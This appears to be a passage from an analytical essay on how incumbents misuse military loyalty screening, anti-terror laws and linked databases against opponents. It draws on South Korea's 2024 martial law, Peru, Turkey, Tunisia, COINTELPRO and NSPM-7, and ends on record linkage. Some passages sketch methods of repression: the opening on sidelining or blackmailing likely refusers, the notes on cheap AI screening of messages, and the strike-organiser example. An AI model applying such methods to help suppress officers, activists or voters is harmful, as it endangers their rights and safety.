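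Suppose ten commanders all privately oppose a self-coup. One would refuse alone, another would refuse once one colleague had, a third once two had, and so on up to the tenth. When the order goes out, the first commander refuses and the other nine follow one by one. But if the president has already replaced the first commander with a loyalist, no one refuses first, and all ten obey. The president may not need a loyal army if he knows which one or two officers would refuse first.

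A leader with this knowledge can promote loyal officers to the few units that matter during a self-coup, usually those near the capital, and pass over likely refusers or retire them early. If a refuser is too senior to remove, the leader may be able to silence them with evidence of a bribe or an affair. During the self-coup, the leader can bypass commanders who might refuse and give orders directly to their subordinates. Apart from the blackmail, all of this can pass for ordinary personnel management, so it is hard to prove afterwards that an officer lost a promotion for the wrong reason.

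### The counterintelligence command's files

South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command was responsible for catching spies in the armed forces and investigating breaches of national security. According to *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026), it also gathered intelligence on military personnel, and those in power often misused it to collect information on political opponents. In 1979 its commander, General Chun Doo-hwan, used it in the mutiny that began his rise to dictatorship. In 2017, while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye, the defense minister had the command draft a plan for martial law in case she stayed in office and people protested. According to an analysis from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2025), the next president, Moon Jae-in, began reforming the security services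 after the plan became public, but Yoon later reversed the reforms.

Yoon also gave key posts in the armed forces, police, prosecution service and intelligence service to people who had attended his high school. They included Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, who took over the counterintelligence command in November 2023, and Kim Yong-hyun, who ran the Presidential Security Service and became defense minister in September 2024. Choosing old schoolmates is a crude way to screen for loyalty without an agency to vet candidates.

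Two teams of special counsels, who are prosecutors independent of the regular service, have investigated the martial law attempt. Cho Eun-suk led one of them, and Kwon Chang-young led another from February to August 2026, to look into what earlier teams had left open. Kwon's team charged Yeo with abuse of power over the command's personnel files. Financial News' *‘DCC Blacklist’ Yeo In-hyung* (2026) describes three sets of allegations:

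- **November 2023.** Yeo had staff identify personnel records and give the Presidential Security Service information on 59 people connected with the command's own Personnel Security Office, including where they came from. A person's home region is a rough guide to politics in South Korea, because the southwest votes heavily for liberals and the southeast for conservatives. If the charge is right, the screening began with the screeners.
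- **March to September 2024.** The same office compiled a file on generals. Prosecutors say Yeo told its head to assume that the chiefs of the Capital Defense Command, the Special Warfare Command and the counterintelligence command would stay in their posts, and that generals who opposed martial law lost promotions. They also say that a deputy national security adviser supplied some of the material.
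- **October 2024.** Yeo ordered checks on about 25 military judges, including their disciplinary records, to learn their inclinations. Military courts can try civilians for some offenses under emergency martial law, which is probably why anyone cared what these judges thought.

The indictment also accuses Yeo of listing senior officers with ties to politicians who were then in opposition and are now in the governing camp, and of using the list against those officers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military ‘Blacklist’*.

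Yeo says the file on generals had nothing to do with martial law and that Shin Won-sik, then defense minister, ordered it. Shin denies this. When Yeo was called as a witness at Yoon's appeal in September 2026, he refused to answer prosecutors' questions because he was on trial separately, but he pointed to an entry recording that General Kang Ho-pil had opposed the push for martial law after a trip to Hawaii in July 2024 and wanted to retire. Yet Kang was still among the candidates for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

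That is a fair point, since a blacklist would not normally put an opponent forward for the top job. But the entry also means that the command was recording a general's opinion of martial law months before Yoon declared it, which a routine promotion review should not need to do. The trial over the files was still at an early stage in September.

### The night of December 3, 2024

Yoon declared martial law late in the evening. A few days later, Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, told the chairman of parliament's intelligence committee that the president had telephoned him after the declaration. Asia Business Daily's *NIS 1st Deputy Director* gives Hong's account as an opposition legislator relayed it. By that account, Yoon told Hong to "arrest everyone and clean up", promised his service the power to investigate espionage cases, and ordered him to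 support the counterintelligence command with whatever money or people it needed.

Hong called Yeo to ask what he needed. Yeo said the police were sealing off the National Assembly and that arrest teams had gone out but did not know where to find their targets. He read out a list of people and asked Hong's service to track their locations. The list included the speaker of the Assembly, the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, a former chief justice, a broadcaster and Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party. Yeo planned to arrest them in two rounds and hold them at the command's facilities. Hong recalled thinking this was crazy. When the service's leaders met, its director, Cho Tae-yong, suggested discussing the matter in the morning.

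Hong lost his job within days. He said he had heard from several people that the president blamed him for the failure of martial law.

Yoon denies the central accusations. At his trial in November 2025, he attacked the memo in which Hong had noted the names and compared the handwriting to worms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hong Jangwon Faces Yoon for First Time in 9 Months*. Kim Dae-woo, who headed the command's investigators, also described the list, testifying that Yeo had him write down 14 names, including Lee's and Han's. Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Officer Testifies* reports that Kim asked what the charges were and Yeo said he didn't know. Kim added that he never ordered his own staff to arrest anyone, because he expected police investigators to do it.

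Two later rulings also support the core of Hong's account. In August 2026 an appeals court sentenced Cho Tae-yong to two and a half years for falsely saying, days after martial law, that Yoon had ordered no arrests. The Korea Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Cho had received a report of an arrest order that day. In September another court found Yeo guilty of trying to arrest politicians.

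Although the command kept files on officers, it did not know where a handful of famous people were on the night it wanted them. It had to ask another agency for help, and Hong could later testify about that request.

### Why it failed within hours

The Assembly demanded an end to martial law within two and a half hours of Yoon's declaration, and he agreed about six hours after declaring it. All 190 members present voted for the demand, including 18 of the 108 members from his party. Chin and Wright think it very unusual that he apparently acted without first securing the support of his party's leaders.

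The constitution requires a majority of all 300 members, or 151 votes, to lift martial law, so Yoon would have had to keep 40 of those 190 people out of the chamber. Kim Dae-woo's arrest list had only 14 names, and several were not legislators, so Yoon also needed soldiers to block or remove the rest of the 40.

Yoon had reason to trust the soldiers' commanders. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun led the Special Warfare Command, one of the three commands whose chiefs were allegedly to stay in place. Kwak says Yoon called him while his troops were trying to enter the National Assembly and told him to "break down the door" and "drag people out", and that he disobeyed, according to Michigan Public's *In South Korea, insurrection charges are closing in on the president* (2024). JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon told the Constitutional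 Court he never ordered the military to drag legislators out.

Further down the chain of command, Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of the Capital Defense Command received an order to remove legislators and told reinforcements to wait at the north end of Seogang Bridge, across the river from the Assembly. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, Cho said he had taken the deployment for an unannounced counterterrorism drill and had kept the troops at the bridge so that they would not have to act.

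Screening generals does little about colonels who might refuse orders. Suppose a self-coup needs three commanders and ten field officers to obey, each commander is 80 percent likely to do so and each field officer 90 percent, and they decide independently. The chance that all 13 obey is 18 percent. If screening finds commanders who are 98 percent reliable, the chance rises to only 33 percent. It reaches 77 percent if screening also finds field officers who are 98 percent reliable.

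The files at issue in Yeo's case cover generals, 25 judges and 59 people connected with one office, which is about as many as a small staff can study by hand. But an army has thousands of majors and colonels. Automated reading would help a president most with these officers, by showing which battalions to send and which to leave in barracks.

Observers disagree about what stopped Yoon. GIGA argues that the attempt failed only because the opposition and the public resisted so quickly. Lee livestreamed himself rushing to the Assembly and called on people to defend it, and civilians physically kept troops from the main hall. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* credits the military's self-restraint. Neither explanation works well alone. Armed special forces could have forced their way past unarmed people, but only by hurting them, so the crowd made it much harder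 for soldiers who already had doubts to obey. GIGA itself describes soldiers who refused or stalled, and says the late arrival of troops gave legislators time to get in.

Poor planning also helped Yoon's self-coup fail. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the court that convicted him observed that his plan was not highly sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. A better-organized president with the same loyalists might have succeeded.

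### Verdicts and appeals

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and a criminal court convicted him of leading an insurrection in February 2026. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that five generals were sentenced that September. None of the insurrection sentences in the table is final.

| Defendant | Role | Sentence at first trial | Sentence sought on appeal |
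|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life | Death |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defense minister | 30 years | Life |
| Noh Sang-won | Retired head of military intelligence | 18 years | 30 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years | 20 years |
| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years | 15 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years | – |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense Command | 15 years | – |
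| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence Command | 12 years | – |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 10 years | – |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Special Warfare Command | 9 years | – |

The Seoul High Court will rule on the first five on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). Yoon maintains that the constitution allowed him to declare martial law and that he wanted to warn the public that the opposition was paralyzing the government. Kim Yong-hyun also defends the declaration, and Noh says he has no regrets. Cho Ji-ho says he regrets not opposing the orders.

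The trial court convicted Yoon of insurrection because he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from working. It did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges worried doing so would deter presidents from using the army in a real emergency. By the same standard, they acquitted two defendants who, on the evidence, might not have shared Yoon's purpose.

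In a separate case, Yoon, Kim and Yeo are accused of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, an appeals court reduced Yoon's and Kim's sentences in that case from 30 years to 23 and Yeo's from 15 years to 10.

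### Charges against the men who say they balked

Kwon's team indicted Hong himself on August 19, 2026, together with Cho Tae-yong and two other leaders of the intelligence service, according to NewsTomato's *종합특검, 조태용·홍장원 등 4명 기소…국정원 지휘부 내란 가담 혐의* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Hong told staff to set up contacts with the counterintelligence command and the police, and to send people to the police situation room. They accuse another deputy director of having staff pick people for the service to investigate once it regained its power over espionage cases, the same power that Yoon had promised Hong. During the investigation, Hong denied passing the United States a message in support of martial law, according to Eastern Mirror's *South Korea's ex-NIS deputy chief denies allegations of delivering message*.

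On the same day, the team announced charges against Colonel Cho, who had received a medal in 2025 for delaying the troops. Prosecutors say he sent counterterrorism units into the Assembly grounds, told them to work with special forces to move legislators out, and was still ordering troops in after the vote (최, 2026, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*). The earlier special counsel had judged that he responded passively or in effect refused, and did not prosecute him. Seoul Shinmun expected both trials to start after the Chuseok holiday in late September, with the courts also considering whether the indictments were procedurally sound (*홍장원·조성현 재판 추석 후 본격화… ‘영웅 vs 피고인’ 법원 판단은*, 2026).

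Hong's story and the charges against him could both be true, because an official can pass on an order and reconsider an hour later. Kwak's conviction already shows that a late refusal does not clear an officer of what he did earlier. Officers might learn from this to refuse at once, but those who hesitated, and whose testimony prosecutors need, might also learn to say nothing about their hesitation.

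### Breaking up the command

In June 2026 South Korea's Defense Ministry announced that it would dissolve the counterintelligence command and divide its work among three bodies. According to *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (Bahk, 2026), a new Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters looks for foreign spies and terrorist threats and handles cybersecurity. A Defense Security Support Group inspects units and investigates leaks. Criminal investigations of espionage and other national security offenses have moved to the ministry's own investigators.

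The ministry also said it would end the monitoring of military personnel. It promised an outside inspector general, a compliance committee of civilian experts and regular reports to the National Assembly.

Ending the monitoring is the most important change for limiting loyalty screening, because it removes the official reason for keeping files on officers' opinions. It also makes a coup led by a colonel harder to detect. That tradeoff looks worthwhile for South Korea, which has been a democracy since 1987, because Svolik estimates that the risk of a coup is low after two decades of democracy.

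The reform may not last. The government set up the new headquarters by presidential decree, and a later president could presumably change it the same way. Yoon had already undone one round of reforms. The new headquarters will still look for spies among soldiers, so its chief could use counterespionage as a pretext to open a file on a general. All three bodies remain under the defense minister, a post held by one of the plotters in December 2024.

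### Montesinos and the Peruvian army

Fujimori had a firmer hold on his army when he closed Peru's Congress in April 1992. He had won the presidency two years earlier as an outsider with almost no party and few friends among the generals, but Vladimiro Montesinos made up for those weaknesses. The army had expelled Montesinos, then a captain, in the 1970s. He became a lawyer and helped Fujimori out of legal trouble during the 1990 campaign. Officially he was only an adviser, but in practice he ran the National Intelligence Service, and he knew a great deal about officers' careers and rivalries.

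Fujimori replaced the heads of the navy and the air force as soon as he took office. In November 1991 he issued a decree that let the president choose the commanders of the armed forces and keep them past the normal retirement age. The following month General Nicolás Hermoza, an ally of Montesinos, took over the army and kept the post until 1998. Fujimori changed the law on promotions first, whereas Yeo allegedly tried to influence promotions through a file.

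The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup* notes that Fujimori had the military's support when he announced the self-coup on television. Troops occupied Congress and detained politicians, and the commanders publicly backed him. That November, a group of officers under General Jaime Salinas Sedó planned to arrest Fujimori and restore the constitution. The government uncovered the plot and arrested them, which protected a leader who had already overthrown the constitutional order.

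Later in the decade, Montesinos bribed legislators, judges and television owners and filmed many of the payments, which gave him a hold over the people he paid. In 1999 he had hundreds of officers sign a pledge endorsing the self-coup, so that none of them could easily disown it. The tapes eventually led to his downfall. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast one that showed him paying an opposition legislator to change sides, and Fujimori's government fell about two months later.

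It is hard to say how much difference Montesinos made in 1992. In polls, roughly four in five Peruvians approved of closing Congress, and officers had drafted plans for authoritarian rule before Fujimori became president. The army was fighting the Shining Path insurgency and wanted fewer restraints, so it might have gone along with any president who offered them. Montesinos probably mattered more afterwards, by keeping control of officers like Salinas who might have turned the army against Fujimori. Yoon had no such popularity, and South Koreans overwhelmingly opposed martial law at first.

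Another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022. He had no enthusiastic public support and no reliable ally in the army. The armed forces and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him the same day.

### What officers don't tell their superiors

Files on loyalty mostly contain what officers let others hear, and officers know that their careers depend on what they say. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think, a problem that scholars of autocracy call the dictator's dilemma.

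Suppose that 30 percent of officers would refuse an illegal order, but four in five of them hide it. Of every 100 officers, six admit their doubts and 94 profess loyalty, but 24 of those 94, or 26 percent, would still refuse. The six lose their promotions because of the screening, and the president learns almost nothing about the rest.

Officers are more honest in messages to a spouse or an old friend than in answers to a superior, so a system that reads private messages would judge their loyalty better, at least until they learned about it. But the staff who summarize the results also want to please their superiors. An intelligence chief who owes his post to the president has little to gain by reporting that the generals oppose martial law.

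The South Korean case suggests that even an accurate record of someone's opinion can be a poor guide to their behavior. By Yeo's account, the command knew that Kang opposed martial law. Kwon's team has since charged Kang with carrying it out, alleging that he convened an emergency team on the night and ordered regional martial law commands to form. If that is right, Kang helped carry out in December what he had objected to in July, while Kwak, whom the planners allegedly wanted to keep in place, says he refused at the door of the chamber. At the time of the screening, neither man had yet faced a crowd of civilians or a president demanding results by phone.

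## Anti-terror and anti-coup powers used against political opponents

An executive can also use the information its agencies collect to prosecute people. Laws against terrorism and coups suit this purpose well because they let the state punish people before any violence happens, often for belonging to a group rather than for their own actions. Parliaments usually pass such laws after an attack, with a particular enemy in mind, but the laws have to define that enemy in general terms, so a later government can apply them to other people who fit the definition.

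### How a power moves from one threat to another

Broad definitions of terrorism are the most obvious way to turn anti-terror powers against political opponents. In Turkey, a person can be guilty of belonging to an armed terrorist organization without ever touching a weapon, so the law's reach depends on how broadly courts define membership. Investigators can then use guilt by association to extend suspicion to people who merely know a suspect. If they treat the 50 people a suspect calls most often as suspects too, and do the same for each of those 50, one name can lead to as many as 2,550 others.

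Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency in November 2015, after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Within weeks, the authorities used emergency powers to put 24 climate activists under house arrest ahead of a United Nations climate conference. The state of emergency ended two years later, after parliament had written milder versions of several of these powers into ordinary law.

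An agency that collects messages for one purpose can also search them years later for another. By then the government may have changed its mind about which groups are dangerous, and people can't change what they already wrote. AI makes such searches cheap. At the earlier estimate of about 50 cents per person per year for GPT-5.6 Luna, rereading ten years of someone's messages would cost about $5.

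### Turkey after the failed coup of 2016

Turkey's government faced a real and deadly coup attempt on the night of July 15, 2016. More than 8,000 military personnel bombed the parliament building, took the chief of the general staff hostage and fired on people who came out to stop them, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye to mark 10th anniversary of failed coup* reports that 253 people were killed, including 34 civilians on one Istanbul bridge, and more than 2,700 were injured.

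The government blamed the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania, whose movement ran schools, businesses and a bank. Turkish officials call the movement FETÖ and say it spent years placing loyalists in the army, the courts and the ministries. Gülen, who died in 2024, denied any involvement. But the worry about infiltration was reasonable. In 2012 a court had convicted more than 300 officers of an earlier coup plot, partly on the basis of documents that were dated 2003 but used a typeface Microsoft didn't release until 2007. Many Turks blame Gülenist police and prosecutors for the forgery, although Erdoğan's government supported the trial at the time.

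The day after the 2016 coup attempt, Turkish authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, which suggests they already had a list. The government then declared a state of emergency and extended it seven times, until July 2018. A single decree dismissed 50,875 public employees, more than half of them from the education ministry, and total dismissals eventually reached about 125,000. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, Erdoğan narrowly won a referendum that greatly strengthened the presidency.

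ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from public app stores. In early 2016, Turkey's National Intelligence Organization got into the app's main server in Lithuania, and by May it was sharing data on users with other agencies. The data didn't prevent the coup attempt that July. The warning came from an army major who went to the intelligence agency on the afternoon of the attempt. Afterward, the authorities used the data to find people to arrest.

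Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher in Kayseri, was one of these people. The police classified him as an "orange" user without explaining what the color meant. Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of the app. The data showed connections over three weeks in October 2015, and a court sentenced him to more than six years in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organization. The other evidence was his account at a Gülen-linked bank and his membership of a trade union and a teachers' association, all legal at the time. An intelligence agency had gathered the app data, and a judge did not authorize examining it until December 2016, when thousands of people were already under suspicion.

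The authorities identified about 100,000 ByLock users. Even if everyone later convicted in the trials over the coup itself had used the app, they would be only 5 percent of that number. Some identifications were also wrong. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that other apps had redirected 11,480 phones to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge.

The European Court of Human Rights held, by 11 votes to 6, that Yalçınkaya's conviction violated the rule against punishment without law. Turkish law required proof that a member had a lasting link to the organization and knew and shared its violent aims. The Turkish courts had inferred all this from his use of the ByLock app, whatever his messages contained. The European Court also found the trial unfair because the defense never got the raw data. It ruled that using his union membership as evidence violated his freedom of association.

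The judgment is narrower than some of Turkey's critics suggest. The judges accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary app, that using it could indicate some connection with the Gülen movement, and that the coup attempt had created an emergency threatening the life of the nation. In such an emergency, a government may suspend some rights, but not the protection against punishment without law.

Turkish courts have been slow to follow the ruling. One convicted Yalçınkaya again in September 2024. In May 2026 the European Court ruled against Turkey in the case of Şaban Yasak, who had supervised students in a Gülen-linked network. The evidence against him included his job, a small bank deposit, call records and testimony that he used a code name (Yeşil 2026, *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*). Seven of the 17 judges dissented. One argued that whether evidence proves intent is a question about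 fair trials, and that the court was starting to dictate the content of national criminal law. This concern is reasonable, but the majority objected that the Turkish court had barely explained how it inferred intent.

The prosecutions have gone far beyond the people who took part in the coup. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has investigated more than 720,000, convicted 127,000 over alleged Gülen links* quotes the justice minister as saying in July 2026 that authorities had taken legal action against 720,338 people and convicted 127,102. The outlet is close to the Gülen movement, but the minister gave the numbers to a pro-government newspaper. The 289 trials over the coup itself produced 4,891 convictions, or about one for every 26 in the larger total. Courts acquitted another 2,870 people in those trials, according to Haberler's *FETÖ'NÜN 15 TEMMUZ DARBE GİRİŞİMİNİN 10. YILI* (2026).

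Turkish Minute describes an even weaker kind of evidence. When an alleged member appears in phone records, investigators assume that the numbers called just before and after also belong to Gülenists, although they don't know what anyone said. They have used this method heavily against soldiers. Because the test is so easy to meet, a president could use it as a pretext for removing officers.

### How far the cases reach Turkey's opposition politicians

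Prosecutors have used anti-terror law against politicians with no link to Gülen. Selahattin Demirtaş, who led the main pro-Kurdish party, lost his parliamentary immunity two months before the coup attempt, and police arrested him on terrorism charges during the state of emergency that followed. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2020 that his detention served to stifle political debate.

Osman Kavala, a civil society leader, is serving a life sentence under a Turkish law against overthrowing the government over the 2013 demonstrations in Istanbul's Gezi Park. In *Case of Kavala v. Türkiye (no. 2)* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights criticized the Turkish courts for not analyzing whether his activities had caused any of the violence, although the offense requires force. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Türkiye* (2026), the European Court also found that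 the authorities had acted in bad faith.

The cases against Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and Erdoğan's strongest rival, mostly rest on laws other than anti-terror and anti-coup laws. Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage e case* reports that he has been in jail since March 2025 over corruption allegations and that prosecutors want 15 to 20 years in a separate espionage case. When police detained him, prosecutors also accused him of aiding Kurdish militants, but the court jailed him only on the corruption charges. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* reports that in November 2026 another court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison and banned him from politics over alleged irregularities at a party congress. He denies wrongdoing.

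If these prosecutions are political, as his party says, they suggest that a government with enough influence over courts can remove a rival without anti-terror laws. That influence isn't complete. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top court again finds Gezi defendant's rights violated* reports that Turkey's Constitutional Court has twice ruled in favor of Tayfun Kahraman, another Gezi defendant, but that an Istanbul court refused to carry out the first ruling.

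### Tunisia's conspiracy trials

Tunisia's trials followed a self-coup by the incumbent, whereas Turkey's had followed an attack on the incumbent. President Saied suspended parliament in July 2021 with the army's help. In February 2023 his government began arresting opposition politicians, lawyers and businesspeople for alleged conspiracy against state security. Several of them had been discussing how to unite the opposition, and some had met foreign diplomats.

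Tunisian prosecutors relied partly on a counterterrorism law that parliament passed in 2015 by 174 votes to none, after jihadists killed dozens of tourists. Members of the Islamist party Ennahda voted for the law, and prosecutors later used it against Ennahda's leaders. Successive presidents have also kept renewing the state of emergency declared after a bombing in November 2015.

The main trial took three hearings. The judges made jailed defendants take part by video, and lawyers complained that much of the case depended on anonymous witnesses. In April 2025 the court convicted 37 people and sentenced them to between four and 66 years in prison. That November an appeals court acquitted three and sentenced the other 34 to between five and 45 years, raising some sentences and cutting others. Within about a week, police had arrested three well-known defendants who had been free during the appeal,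 including Ahmed Nejib Chebbi, who was in his eighties. Rached Ghannouchi, who had been speaker of the suspended parliament, received 14 years in a second conspiracy case in July 2025.

It is hard to believe Saied when he says that the courts are independent and that he is defending the country from people who conspired with foreigners. In 2022 he gave himself the power to dismiss judges and used it on 57 of them the same day. After the first arrests, he said that anyone who cleared the accused would be their accomplice.

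After a self-coup, a plan to restore the old constitution can legally resemble a plot against the state. In the Tunisian trials, the government exploited this without advanced surveillance, because informers, seized phones and a frightened judiciary were enough. With better surveillance, it would mainly have learned of the opposition's meetings sooner.

### The FBI's COINTELPRO

The United States, an established democracy with independent courts, has also used surveillance against domestic opponents. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a secret effort to disrupt domestic groups. It began with the Communist Party, which took money from the Soviet Union, and spread to the Ku Klux Klan, Black organizations and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and provoked fights between rival groups.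 In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape from its hidden microphones with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

The program ended after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and mailed them to newspapers. A Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, counted 2,370 COINTELPRO actions that FBI headquarters had approved. It also found that the FBI had investigated the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organization, for more than 25 years over possible communist ties. A report in the first year of that investigation had said the NAACP tended to avoid communists. Congress's auditors estimated that only about 1.3 percent of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases led to a conviction.

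The Church Committee found that presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, received political intelligence from the FBI. Lyndon Johnson had FBI agents report on civil rights activists at the 1964 Democratic convention. Nixon's wiretaps, supposedly meant to stop leaks of national security secrets, continued on two former officials after they went to work for a Democratic senator who was a likely rival.

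This history supports the premise that incumbents direct the agencies, but with an exception. In 1970 Nixon approved a plan to let the agencies burgle homes and open mail more freely. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, objected, and Nixon withdrew the plan within days. Hoover was already running COINTELPRO and probably cared more about protecting the FBI from scandal than about anyone's rights.

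### The 2025 memorandum on political violence

In September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). It orders the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which FBI agents work with other agencies and local police, to investigate crimes connected with recruiting or radicalizing people for political violence. The task forces must also investigate funders and employees of organizations that aid the perpetrators. The Treasury must trace the money, and the Internal Revenue Service must ensure that no tax-exempt group finances such violence "directly or indirectly".

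Two features of the text could widen its reach. The attorney general's priorities for domestic terrorism must include trespass and civil disorder as well as assault and threats, although federal law defines domestic terrorism as acts dangerous to human life. Trump also lists beliefs he considers common threads in the violence, including anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and tells the attorney general to identify motives and behaviors that could help find potential attackers. The task forces report their progress to the president through his homeland security adviser.

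The administration defends the memorandum by pointing to Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life, the killing of a healthcare executive and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) presents the plan as a way to disrupt every stage of organized violence. The memorandum creates no new crime and requires agencies to follow existing law. Joe Biden's administration published its own national strategy against domestic terrorism in 2021, which called for confronting violence regardless of ideology. Trump's list of attacks leaves out the killing of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state legislator in Minnesota, three months before Kirk's murder.

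Critics expect investigators to look at lawful opponents. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that Trump has in effect added nonprofits and activists to his list of enemies within. When he signed the memorandum, Trump named George Soros and Reid Hoffman, both large donors to Democrats, as possible funders of the unrest. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Presidential Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025), describes an order issued three days before the memorandum as "purporting to designate" antifa, a loose movement of far-left activists, as a domestic terrorist organization. "Purporting" is accurate because federal law has a procedure for designating foreign groups but none for domestic ones.

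American courts would almost certainly overturn a conviction for opposing capitalism. The larger risk is an investigation that never leads to a conviction, because a charity may lose its bank and donors long before it could win in court.

The administration has taken several steps to carry out the policy. In November 2025 the State Department announced terrorist designations for four European far-left groups, which makes it a crime for Americans to give them material support. According to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent instructions the next month to all federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies. She told agencies to search their files for information on antifa and pass it to the FBI, which is a clear case of searching stored data for a new purpose. DLA Piper's *NSPM-7* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who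 was also acting head of the IRS, said Treasury and the IRS would use their investigative tools.

The best-known antifa prosecution followed a July 2025 attack on an immigration detention center in Texas, in which someone shot a police officer. In March 2026 a jury convicted eight people of providing material support to terrorists. As in the ByLock cases, prosecutors pointed to the group's encrypted chats, but they also had a shooting and testimony from participants. The attack also came before the memorandum, so the case is weak evidence of whether agencies now pursue peaceful critics. Outsiders will find that hard to tell, because banks are not allowed to disclose that they have reported a customer as suspicious, and most investigations never become public.

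### Where such powers lapsed or courts confined them

Some governments have lost or given up such powers. Nixon's administration claimed that the president could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant to protect national security. In 1972 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, in a case about the bombing of a CIA office in Michigan. The government obeyed and dropped the prosecution rather than disclose what it had overheard.

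Britain began detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial after the September 11 attacks. In 2004 its highest court ruled by eight to one that this was discriminatory and disproportionate. The judges had no power to strike the law down, but Parliament let it lapse a few months later and replaced it with "control orders", which restricted suspects' movements. These were milder than detention but could apply to British citizens as well as foreigners.

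Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act in February 2022 to clear truckers' protests against pandemic rules, and banks froze some protesters' accounts. The government gave up the powers after nine days. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that invoking the act had been unreasonable. The ruling may discourage a future government, but a ruling that takes about two years would come too late to help people resisting a self-coup.

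In India, voters ended an emergency that the courts had failed to stop. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared it in June 1975, after a court had voided her election. Her government jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, including opposition leaders, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the detainees couldn't challenge their imprisonment in court. She called an election in 1977, according to some accounts because intelligence officials had told her she would win, and lost. The new parliament repealed the detention law and amended the constitution to allow an emergency only over war, external aggression or armed rebellion, and no longer over "internal disturbance".

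## Joining government databases

A government that wants to use its powers against particular people must first identify them. It often already has the information, but in separate databases, because the tax office, the benefits agency and the border police each collected records for their own purposes. Record linkage means matching the entries about one person across these databases.

### How record linkage works

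The easiest way to link two databases is through an identifier that appears in both, such as a U.S. Social Security number. Software finds the entries with the same number and joins them. People mistype numbers and sometimes steal them, so a well-designed system also checks the name or birth date.

Without a shared identifier, the software has to estimate whether two entries describe the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized the standard method in 1969. For each field, it compares how often two entries agree when they belong to the same person with how often they agree when they belong to strangers. These invented numbers show the idea:

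| Field | Same person agrees | Strangers agree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Birth date | 97% | 1 in 25,000 | 24,250 |
| Address | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

Multiplying the ratios gives the strength of the evidence. It has to be very strong, because an entry picked at random from a file of 300 million people has only a 1 in 300 million chance of being the right one. If all three fields agree, the odds of a true match are better than 100,000 to 1. If the name and birth date agree but the address doesn't, the chance of a true match is about 24 percent. The person may have moved, but a file that size also contains, on average, 0.6 strangers with the same name and birth date.

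An agency joining databases has to decide how much evidence it needs to treat two records as the same person's. With a low threshold, it can match people who have moved or changed their names, but it also attaches some people's records to someone else.

### Finding the organizers of a strike

Once the files are linked, an official can learn things from them that he couldn't learn from any single file. Suppose dockworkers in a country of 10 million people are quietly planning a strike at five ports, and the government wants to know who is organizing it.

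| Source | What the record shows | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Works at one of the five ports | 12,000 |
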